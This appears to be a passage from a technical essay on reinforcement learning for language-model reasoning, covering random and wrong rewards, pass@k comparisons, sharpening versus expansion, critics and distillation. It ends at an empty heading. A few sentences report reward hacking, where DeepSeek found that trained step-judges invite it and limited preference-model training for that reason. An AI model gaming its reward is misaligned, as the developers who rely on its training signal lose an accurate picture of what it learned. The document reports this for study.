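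According to Wang and colleagues, training on the sail problem improved more than the model's formatting. The model was solving the problem almost every time within 100 steps, yet its average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. By then the rewards carried little new information about the answer, so the later improvement can't have come from that.

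Training on a single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 30 points or more for almost every problem tried. The exceptions were problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar limit across tasks. Training on one example worked for Llama and Qwen on some kinds of logic puzzle, but only where the model was already well suited to the task.

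### Random and wrong rewards

If the base model already had almost all the ability it shows after reward training, the rewards might not even have to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with several kinds of faulty reward. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points. Rewards for matching a wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for the right format alone by 13.8.

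The random rewards are the most puzzling, because they contain no information about the answers. If a reward doesn't depend on the attempt, the plain policy gradient is zero on average, so the updates should change the model randomly without improving it. Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to GRPO's cap on large updates. A typical cap stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% of its current value in one round. This can limit a token at 2%, but never one at 95%, because its probability can't rise that much anyway. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already does often. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included reasoning in computer code, which tends to give it correct answers.

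*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the cap's effect is too small. It attributes the gains to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right makes fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce.

Others suspect contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. It also found that the Qwen models score much lower when problems are given in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from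 training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without that format.

Prompts can have as large an effect as random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, compared their trained models with baselines that were too low. They think a claim of better reasoning should at least require the trained model to beat the untrained one with a good prompt.

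Memorisation doesn't explain every gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of it in two Qwen models on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench, where accuracy also rose a little. Accuracy there improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. This suggests that all three kinds of training strengthened something already in the model.

Whatever the mechanism, a Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence that it learned anything from the rewards. Most of the one-example and 13-parameter experiments used Qwen models. This objection applies less to the rank-1 results on Llama, because random rewards did not help a Llama model of the same size.

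### The same rewards on different base models

The clearest way to separate the three explanations is to keep the training method fixed and change the base model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* did this with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. The researchers trained each copy with either correct or random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorised.

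After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and random rewards raised it by 0.5. The model still had more to learn than either kind of reward could teach it. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, from only 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. By then the model needed only a little information, but it had to be the right information, which the correct rewards provided.

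The next copy had seen another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage of next-token training on data closer to the target tasks. Its accuracy started at 13.5%, and random rewards now raised it by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. The base model already had almost all the ability shown in those runs, because the rewards did not depend on which answers were correct.

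The limit of one bit per reward was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the gains differed so much. The model's initial accuracy doesn't explain it either, since two copies that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

In another test, the researchers trained the copy from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had produced the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had produced them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. The same training therefore had more effect on the better-prepared model.

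The prompt also mattered. A copy of the model from later in mid-training was trained on prompts in which random tokens replaced the problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% under random rewards when the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% without the instruction. The instruction led the model to produce mathematical reasoning that the updates could strengthen, even though it gave no information about any answer.

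However, random rewards were unreliable. Across twelve copies from mid-training, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. Correct rewards may carry few bits, but those bits can make a large improvement dependable. Training the 13-parameter adapter with random rewards would show how much of Qwen's improvement depended on correct ones.

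## Whether reward adds abilities or selects among them

With correct rewards, the copy of OLMo-2 from the end of pretraining went from 2.5% accuracy to an average of 82%. If it started out solving every problem about once in 40 attempts, training only had to make existing successes more frequent. Researchers call this sharpening. But the model might instead have solved one problem in 40 every time and the others never. Training would then have had to make it able to solve new problems, which researchers call expansion. Accuracy in single attempts can't distinguish the two, so researchers let both the base model and the trained model try each problem many times.

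### Curves that cross

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that on a test of ten problems, a base model solves each of eight problems 5% of the time and never solves the other two. One kind of training turns it into Model A, which solves six of those eight 60% of the time and never solves the other four problems on the test. Another kind turns it into Model B, which solves nine of the ten 60% of the time.

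| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 36% | 54% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% | 90% |
| 32 | 65% | 60% | 90% |
| 128 | 80% | 60% | 90% |

Model A is nine times as accurate as the base model in a single attempt, but the base model scores higher when each gets 28 or more attempts. Training sharpened Model A but left it unable to solve two problems that the base model could solve. Model B solves at least one problem that the base model never solves, so its curve stays higher however many attempts are allowed.

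To measure pass@k, researchers generate n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The usual estimate, which Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, also use, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. For example, if 4 of 64 attempts are correct, pass@16 is 69%. A test's overall score is the average over its problems.

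Real curves often cross as the first two do in the table. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models were ahead with few attempts on every maths benchmark, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming tasks and maths problems with pictures gave the same pattern.

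The base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. For two of these problems, Yue and colleagues also calculated, token by token, the probability of the trained model's solutions under the base model. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more probable solutions. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

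The trained models' less varied answers explain only part of why the curves cross. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random until its answers had the same entropy as the base model's, but it still fell behind at large k. By contrast, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model raised the curve at every k. They concluded that the base model limits what current reward training can achieve. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS.

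By one measure, reward training could also have made the models much better just by selecting more reliably among abilities they already had. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms and compared each trained model's accuracy in one attempt with the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. On problems like those in training, the trained models scored 42.6 to 43.9 points lower.

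### Lucky guesses and easy problems

A model can reach a correct final answer without correct reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would solve about 23% of problems at least once in 256 attempts. If it could narrow each problem to 50 plausible answers, it would solve 99%. Guessing helps a model more when its answers are more varied, and the base model's usually are. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) therefore dispute the conclusion that reward training reduces a model's capacity to reason. They argue that it promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses.

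Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems, those a model got right in less than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guesses were therefore about as common in both models, although the AIME figures cover very few problems. The curves also crossed in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck.

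An average also doesn't show which problems changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The wrong answers came from a test in which the model wrote only its most probable token at each step. When the untrained model instead made 64 varied attempts at each problem, it solved 60% of the problems within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all of them within 64.

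The base model could already solve all 29 problems, as sharpening predicts. But with a sample of only 29, up to about 10% of newly solved problems could still be ones the base model couldn't solve. These were also school-level problems that it already solved in 23.5% of its attempts, so the result doesn't show whether training can enable a model to solve hard problems it couldn't solve before.

### A few changed decisions

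Reward training also changes few of a model's choices. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. As the base model wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems, they checked which token the trained model would have preferred at each position. The two models' top choices differed at 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was undecided. Where they differed, the trained model's top choice was on average the base model's second choice. It fell outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions according to the paper's table, although the paper's text says this never happened.

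Akgül and colleagues conclude that reward training selects among strategies and doesn't teach new ones. In one test, the base model wrote each solution, but they substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, but the match was guaranteed. Both models always wrote their most likely token, so the substitutions reproduced the trained model's text word for word.

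A more informative test replaced tokens only where the base model's entropy was high. The results matched the trained model's in one of the four pairs, came close in another and recovered part of the gain in the other two. Akgül and colleagues then built a training method that corrects the model only at such points, using a few hundred of the model's own attempts. They report that it matches or beats full reinforcement learning. They call the method free of reinforcement learning, but it still uses a checker's verdicts to decide which attempts to encourage. The reported result is evidence that a few hundred verdicts can be enough, which is consistent with the earlier experiments on small adapters and single training problems.

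Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided the circular test by sampling from the base model wherever both models had the same most likely token. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 AIME problems, on which reward training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Substituting the trained model's most likely token wherever the two differed, which was about 4% of all tokens, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Only forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the base model's own most likely token at each disagreement raised it to just 14.7%, so most of the gain beyond the opening came from the trained model's particular choices.

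Zhang and colleagues also tested whether making a base model's likely responses much likelier improves its accuracy. They used power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to a fixed power, here the fourth. On MATH-500 this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reward training raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME. It uses no information about which responses are correct, and a model needs that information to concentrate on correct answers, even if it already produces them sometimes.

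Changing few tokens can still produce a solution that the base model would never have written. Responses with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 came from the trained model. Each of the 250 had a probability of at most 1/2 under the base model, because another token was more probable. The chance that the base model would produce all 250 is therefore at most 2^−250, or about one in 10^75. Many other solutions are also correct, which is why the base model succeeded in 10% of its attempts. The ranking of individual tokens can't show whether the base model could find any correct solution, so that has to be tested with repeated attempts, as pass@k does.

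### The training method can cause the narrowing

The base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The borrowed tokens gave the base model most of the accuracy gain from training, and its solutions were more varied than the trained model's. The choices that make a trained model more accurate can therefore be at least partly separated from the loss of variety that limits it over many attempts.

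Hayes and colleagues found similar evidence by changing the training method. Evolution strategies use rewards without a policy gradient. The program makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise ε to the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then updates the model's parameters θ:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · (r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₂ + … + r_Nε_N)

Here α sets the size of the step and each r is a copy's score relative to the others. The model moves towards the noise that improved its copies and away from the noise that made them worse.

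Hayes and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters this way on GSM8K or MATH. On GSM8K, the policy gradient typically did better with one attempt, and evolution strategies did better with two or more. Models trained with evolution strategies stayed ahead of their base models in all the comparisons up to 128 attempts, while models trained with policy gradients eventually fell behind theirs in several. For the larger models, the policy-gradient versions came from other research groups, so the training may have differed in other ways. Still, both methods learned from the same kind of reward, so a reward with few bits doesn't have to narrow what a model can do.

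### Evidence for expansion

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reward much earlier than developers usually do. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality maths data, and saved copies along the way. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32. In other runs, they first fine-tuned the copies on worked solutions, which raised pass@32, but the reward training that followed slightly lowered it. They concluded that reward expands what a base model can do, and that sharpening appears only when fine-tuning comes first.

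Their results also allow a simpler explanation. From 10 billion tokens on, both routes led to about the same pass@32. Fine-tuning had already provided that gain, so rewards had less to add. Reward training looked like expansion or sharpening depending on which model they used as the baseline.

The early result is notable because the model reached that level without seeing a worked solution during this stage of training. But some runs that started from the earliest copies of the model failed to improve, and the reported gains exclude them. Direct reward training was also less effective on the harder MATH problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining. A model four times as large was more accurate but didn't gain more from rewards. Fine-tuning on about 23 worked solutions per problem beat direct reward training at 8 and 32 attempts.

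*KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, claims that reward also expands the abilities of agents that search through documents. Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to write reports from biomedical abstracts. Over three rounds of reinforcement learning, its average score rose from 66 to 85 out of 100. After the third round, the better of two reports by the trained model scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the base model. Databricks describes this result as the trained model solving problems in two attempts that the base model can't solve in 16.

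This comparison doesn't show that training expanded the model's abilities. In the earlier example, training gave Model A no new abilities, yet it solves 50% of its problems in two attempts, while the base model solves 45% in 16. The reports also received partial credit, so a higher score could mean that a report contained more of the required facts. Ruling out sharpening would require the trained model to stay ahead even when the base model makes far more than 16 attempts.

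Databricks also tested a second model, trained to find an entity that meets several conditions. Of the questions that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. The training data didn't include these questions, so the model must have improved by practising on others. But a model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 44% chance of failing all 16, and a 56% chance of solving it at least once in another 16. The base model would therefore probably have solved some of the 37.2% if it had tried again.

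Another experiment on the same search task shows more directly what training improved. During a long search, the agent has to summarise its earlier steps to fit the available space. When the trained model wrote these summaries for the base model, which did the searching, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Training had made the model better at deciding what to keep, although the rewards judged only final answers. This could be a new ability or an old one made reliable.

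*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports an expansion in what models can solve, measured over a much larger number of attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they identified the problems a model could solve in 256 attempts and chose about 20 near that limit. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those problems, then used GRPO on a wider set. Average pass@256 over three maths benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, whereas plain reward training lowered it by 0.5 points.

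The teacher's solutions added information that no reward had provided, so reward alone did not produce these gains. Yue and colleagues had already found that a stronger model's solutions can raise the whole curve. But Cai and colleagues needed only about 60 solutions per model, which fits the idea that well-chosen text can bring problems close enough to what the model can solve for rewards to become useful. Two of the three benchmarks were AIME tests with 30 problems each, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, so the average over five models is more reliable than any one of those scores.

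### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of attempts. The last column of the table compares the trained model with its base model.

| Study | Source of learning | Attempts | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva | Reward | 128 | About 9 points behind |
| Cai and colleagues, plain training | Reward | 256 | 0.5 points behind |
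| *KARL*, report writing | Reward, three rounds | 16 | Ahead |
| Bansal and colleagues, early copies | Reward | 32 | Ahead |
| Hayes and colleagues | Reward, by evolution strategies | 128 | Ahead |
| Cai and colleagues, curriculum | Reward and a teacher's solutions | 256 | 9.8 points ahead |

KARL and the early copies were ahead of their base models at 16 and 32 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts, so many of the trained models would also have seemed to gain new abilities if testing had stopped that early. Zhang and colleagues' trained model solved 40% of the AIME problems in 16 attempts, compared with 30% for its base model. The claims of new abilities based on more than 100 attempts involve a different training method or a teacher.

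Earlier fine-tuning explains less than Bansal and colleagues suggest. Yue and colleagues trained their maths models with rewards straight after pretraining, and the base models still solved more problems than the reward-trained ones when both were given enough attempts. The maths data in Qwen's pretraining may have had an effect similar to fine-tuning on solutions, but the same result appeared with Llama. What a model has already learned probably matters more than when it learned it.

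Longer training may add new abilities or only strengthen existing ones. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and counted correct answers both with and without a strict format requirement. Early training raised the share of answers that were correct and in the right format from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format changed much less. After another 2,000 steps, the share correct in any format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. This later gain was in reasoning rather than formatting, but it was measured on single attempts, so the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Du and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Liu and others, which found that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model solves.

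Yue and colleagues found the opposite within one run, where more training on a fixed set of 2,000 problems reduced pass@256. KARL improved with each round at every number of attempts up to 16, but the improved agent also helped generate the next round's data. Extra training steps may therefore help mainly when they come with new problems of the right difficulty. Verma (2026) titled a chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", but his runs used only one or a few graphics processors, so they can't show what much longer training would do.

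Task type may matter most, because making a model more reliable at many small steps can have the same effect as adding an ability. Suppose a search takes 20 steps, all of which must go right, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the search about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes it 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in a test with 100 attempts, usually only the trained model would solve the problem. A short maths problem has fewer steps over which such gains can multiply. This could explain why agents that use tools show expansion more readily, though nobody has confirmed it by running KARL's base model for hundreds of attempts.

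### When an answer counts as "already there"

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in that sense even an untrained model already contains every proof and program. Tests often exclude the least probable tokens, which makes some texts impossible, but the researcher chooses that setting. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given astronomically many attempts. They defend their comparison because base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to be practical.

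"Already there" therefore has to mean "solvable within a stated number of attempts", and what counts as new depends on that number. Suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2, and on another from 1 in a million to 1 in 2. In 1,024 attempts, the base model would have an 87% chance of solving the first problem at least once and a 0.1% chance of solving the second. By pass@1024, the first improvement would usually count as sharpening and the second as expansion, although both are increases in the probability of a correct answer and differ only in size.

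For a user, making a one-in-a-million success routine is as good as adding a new ability. Before training, the user would have to generate about a million answers and recognise the one that worked. Pass@k assumes that a checker is available to identify it. Without a checker, a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts is of little use, because the user can't tell which answer to trust. Sharpening makes the model's first answer usually right, which is a large practical gain even if the base model's pass@64 was already close to 100%.

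The distinction between adding abilities and selecting among them is still useful, however. Rewards provide almost no help on a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, so improvement must come from practice on other problems it can solve or from outside information. KARL improved in the first way on questions it never trained on, while Cai and colleagues used a teacher to provide outside information. A base model's pass rate on a problem shows whether direct practice is realistic, but it doesn't determine how much skills learned elsewhere can help.

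### Move 37

Go is the hardest case for the view that reward only selects among abilities a model already has. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised professional commentators, and some thought it was a mistake, but it later proved strong. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing this move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human moves, then improved by playing against itself with a reward for winning. It also searched ahead during the match.

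Judged by pass@k, a predictor of human moves could already make the move, since it would have a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 10,000 samples. But about 325 points on the board were empty, so a program that played at random would choose it about 30 times as often, and nobody would say that such a program knew the move. Unlike a random program, AlphaGo could tell that this unlikely move was better than the likely ones. Part of that judgement came from training by reward and the rest came from search.

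Whole games are a better test than single moves of whether reward adds abilities. AlphaZero started from random play and had no human games to imitate. Suppose beating a champion takes 100 good moves, and one in ten available moves is good each time. A random player would make all 100 about once in 10^100 games. No feasible number of random games would be likely to produce such a win, so a program that learns to win regularly has gained an ability in any useful sense. AlphaZero could learn this because it played against itself, which gave it an opponent of about its own strength at every stage.

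Yue and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning finds new strategies in games such as Go. They suggest that it may fail to do so in language models because the space of possible texts is too vast for current methods to explore well, or because the models lack repeated interaction with an environment that could give them new experience. Both explanations concern how language models are trained now, not learning from reward in general.

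Most of the choices that Akgül and colleagues recorded look very different from move 37, because the trained model usually preferred the base model's second choice. The rare tokens from outside the base model's top five are better candidates for a comparable choice. They made up at most 0.12% of positions, but at that rate a 1,000-token solution contains about one. Averages over all positions can't show whether that one token decided the answer.

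## Getting more signal out of each attempt

Each rollout provides at most about one bit when a policy gradient uses only a single pass-or-fail result from the end of the attempt. Schulman's proof shows that an update can reveal no more information than the entropy of the advantage, so developers can get closer to the limit by choosing tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The one-bit limit no longer applies if they score parts of an attempt separately or train on information outside the reward, such as the error message from a failed program.

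### Keeping the outcome uncertain

A verdict carries the most information when the model succeeds about half the time, so developers can choose tasks of that difficulty. Replacing problems that the model solves 1% of the time with problems it solves 50% of the time raises the information per rollout about twelvefold. The rollouts don't get shorter, however, so the information per token rises only to Ord's upper limit.

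A common form of selection is to drop prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. GRPO gives those rollouts an advantage of zero, so dropping them mainly makes room for prompts that produce a gradient. It doesn't save the compute already used to generate them. Suppose a third of the prompts have a pass rate of 1/100, a third 1/2 and a third 99/100. With eight rollouts per prompt, about 38% of the prompts will have both a success and a failure, and the developer will discard the rollouts for the other 62%.

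Choosing prompts before generating any attempts avoids this waste, but it requires an estimate of each prompt's pass rate. Results from earlier in training can provide one, though they go out of date as the model improves. Measuring the pass rate from scratch can take many attempts; Cai and colleagues used 256 per problem.

Self-play keeps the outcome uncertain without any selection. A Go program that beats a champion once in 1,000 games would learn about 0.011 bits per game from playing that champion. Against a copy of itself it wins about half the time, so each result carries close to 1 bit, nearly 90 times as much. The opponent also improves along with the program. The method needs a game whose rules decide the winner. A maths problem has no opponent. One model can write problems for another, but a checker still has to establish the right answers.

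If the model almost never solves any of the available problems, selection leaves nothing to train on. Mid-training on text close to the target tasks can first raise the pass rate away from zero, which makes later verdicts on the model's attempts more informative. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that training Qwen3-8B-Base on a stronger model's answers to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME 2024 before it had learned anything from its own attempts.

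Mid-training can also damage what a model has already learned. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant, on internal company documents, its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was ordinary chat, the model scored 79% on following instructions but only 36% on the document questions.

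### Scoring parts of an attempt

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classifies rewards by how often they arrive. An outcome reward arrives only at the last token, a process reward at the end of each reasoning step, and a token-level reward at every token. If an attempt has 50 steps and each is marked right or wrong, the limit on how much information the rewards can carry rises from 1 bit to 50.

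Someone has to judge the steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek, while developing DeepSeek-R1, found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. A trained model can judge the steps, but DeepSeek concluded that this inevitably leads to reward hacking, as it did in Gernitis's experiment, and that the judge then needs retraining.

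For maths, programming and logic, DeepSeek used fixed rules to check the final answer and its format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training with only these rules raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. For general requests, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with a model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

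DeepSeek also gave up on tree search, the method Go programs use to look ahead. One reason was that the search depends on a value function, and the team found it hard to train one that was fine-grained enough. A value function, also called a critic, is a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished attempt. The change in its prediction after each step gives that step its own advantage.

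Suppose a critic estimates that a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem. The model picks a good method, which raises the estimate to 60%, then makes an arithmetic mistake, which lowers it to 10%, and finally gives a wrong answer. The three steps get advantages of +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, so training encourages the good method and discourages the mistake. If 30% of the attempts in the group had succeeded, GRPO would give every token of this attempt an advantage of −0.3, the sum of those three, and so discourage the good method too.

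A critic helps the model make better use of the verdicts, but it does not raise the limit on information. It learned its predictions from earlier verdicts, so a new attempt still adds at most one bit about which answers earn a reward. A critic that is also given the correct answer is an exception, because that answer is additional information.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, studied when this benefit justifies the cost of training a second model. They measured how closely the update from a batch of attempts points in the direction of the true policy gradient, using the cosine of the angle between the two. On average it is approximately

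c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of attempts in the batch, ν measures the noise in a single attempt and c is the cosine that an unlimited number of attempts would give. A critic usually reduces ν. It can also reduce c, because using its predictions in place of actual results brings its errors into the update.

For example, suppose a critic lowers c from 1 to 0.8 and ν from 4,000 to 1,000. With 100 attempts, the critic raises the cosine from 0.16 to 0.24, but with 10,000 attempts it lowers the cosine from 0.85 to 0.76.

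The noise also grows with the length of the task, because a single reward covers more actions. With a simulated running robot, Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as the length of each attempt increased from 5 to 200 actions. Critics should therefore help most on long tasks with few attempts, and the results on language models fit this prediction.

| Task | Smaller batches | Largest batches |
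|---|---|---|
| Short maths problems | Best critic ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points (4 and 16 attempts) | GRPO level or ahead (1,024 and 4,096 attempts) |
| Operating a computer by typed commands, up to 64 turns | Critics ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512 attempts) | Level within 0.6 points (2,048 attempts) |

On the computer tasks, one version with a critic matched GRPO's result using 91 GPU hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, however, GRPO reached the same accuracy with 18% to 29% less computation. These results come from one training run per setting. The critics also saw information hidden from the model, such as the reference solution in maths or the grading tests on the computer tasks, so the gains may not come only from better use of the verdicts.

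Ordinary critics give their estimate immediately. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that established ways of training value functions were not enough on their own, and proposes critics that write out their reasoning first. DeepSeek's difficulty therefore appears to be partly a matter of technique. The difficulty remains, but value functions for language models now work well enough to save money when attempts are expensive.

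### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation, which Zhu and colleagues used to train small adapters, scores every token without defining steps or predicting outcomes. For each token of the student's attempt, the teacher model calculates how probable it would have found that token, given the text so far. The token then receives the reward

log2(teacher's probability / student's probability)

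If the student gave a token a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 1/16, the reward is −3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, the reward is positive.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated it as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher model's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier text. A reward based only on the final answer would have penalised every token equally.

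Thinking Machines Lab calculates that the information per attempt grows with the number of tokens in distillation, instead of staying fixed as it does in reward training. To measure the benefit, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rewards on maths problems, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, while reward training had taken 70. Each step also took less computation, because distillation used shorter attempts and smaller batches. Overall, distillation needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

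That figure depends on the experiment's conditions. Teacher and student started as the same model, so the student was already capable of the teacher's behaviour. More importantly, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If training the first model with the new skill through reward takes 100 units of compute, each copy takes another 1 or 2. The savings are smaller in two comparisons closer to ordinary practice.

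| Distillation compared with | Result | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training of the teacher itself | Same level as the teacher | 50 to 100 times |
| More fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions | From 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 | 9 to 30 times |
| The Qwen team's reward training | 74.4% on AIME 2024, against 67.6% | About 10 times (1,800 hours of processor time, against 17,920) |

The reduction in compute compared with fine-tuning is an estimate, because Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated how much fine-tuning would be needed to reach 70%. It is 9-fold if the teacher's solutions already exist and 30-fold if the developer has to generate them. None of the three figures includes the compute used to train the teacher.

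In the experiment with the 50- to 100-fold saving, the teacher had learned everything beyond the base model through reward training, which supplied at most one bit per attempt. Thinking Machines Lab interprets reward training as a search that uses most of its computation to try out strategies. Distillation can skip the failed and intermediate strategies and copy the final one. A student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem came close to the teacher's result on AIME 2024, which suggests that the information came from the teacher's scoring of the attempts and hardly at all from the problems.

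The many bits in those scores are therefore information about the teacher. Training on them can bring a student up to the level of an existing model, which is useful wherever such a model is available. A developer whose model is already the best at a task needs a different kind of teacher for distillation.

### Search as the teacher

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without human games, trained its network on the output of a search guided by that same network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and a prediction v of the game's result. The search then explores about 1,600 continuations, guided by p and v, and returns to promising moves more often. The share of the search spent on each move gives new probabilities π(a), which are usually better than p(a).

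After each game, training lowers a loss that, apart from a term to keep the parameters small, is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, +1 or −1. The first term trains the value function. The second is the cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning, with the search's probabilities in place of an expert's answer. The network learned which moves to play by imitating the search, without a policy gradient. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess.

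A game of 200 moves therefore produces one result but 200 sets of target probabilities, each covering up to 362 moves. The information in these targets comes from the rules of Go and from the value function, which learned from earlier results. The search adds almost no information in Shannon's sense, but its computation makes the existing information usable for judging which move is good. Training on the targets improves the network, which makes the next search stronger.

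The method is hard to apply to language models. In Go, each move leads to a known position, and the rules decide who won at the end of the game. A language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at each point, and most tokens give little indication of whether the solution will be correct. Tree search relies on a value function to evaluate partial solutions, and DeepSeek's attempt at it failed because the company had difficulty training one.

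### Error messages and test results

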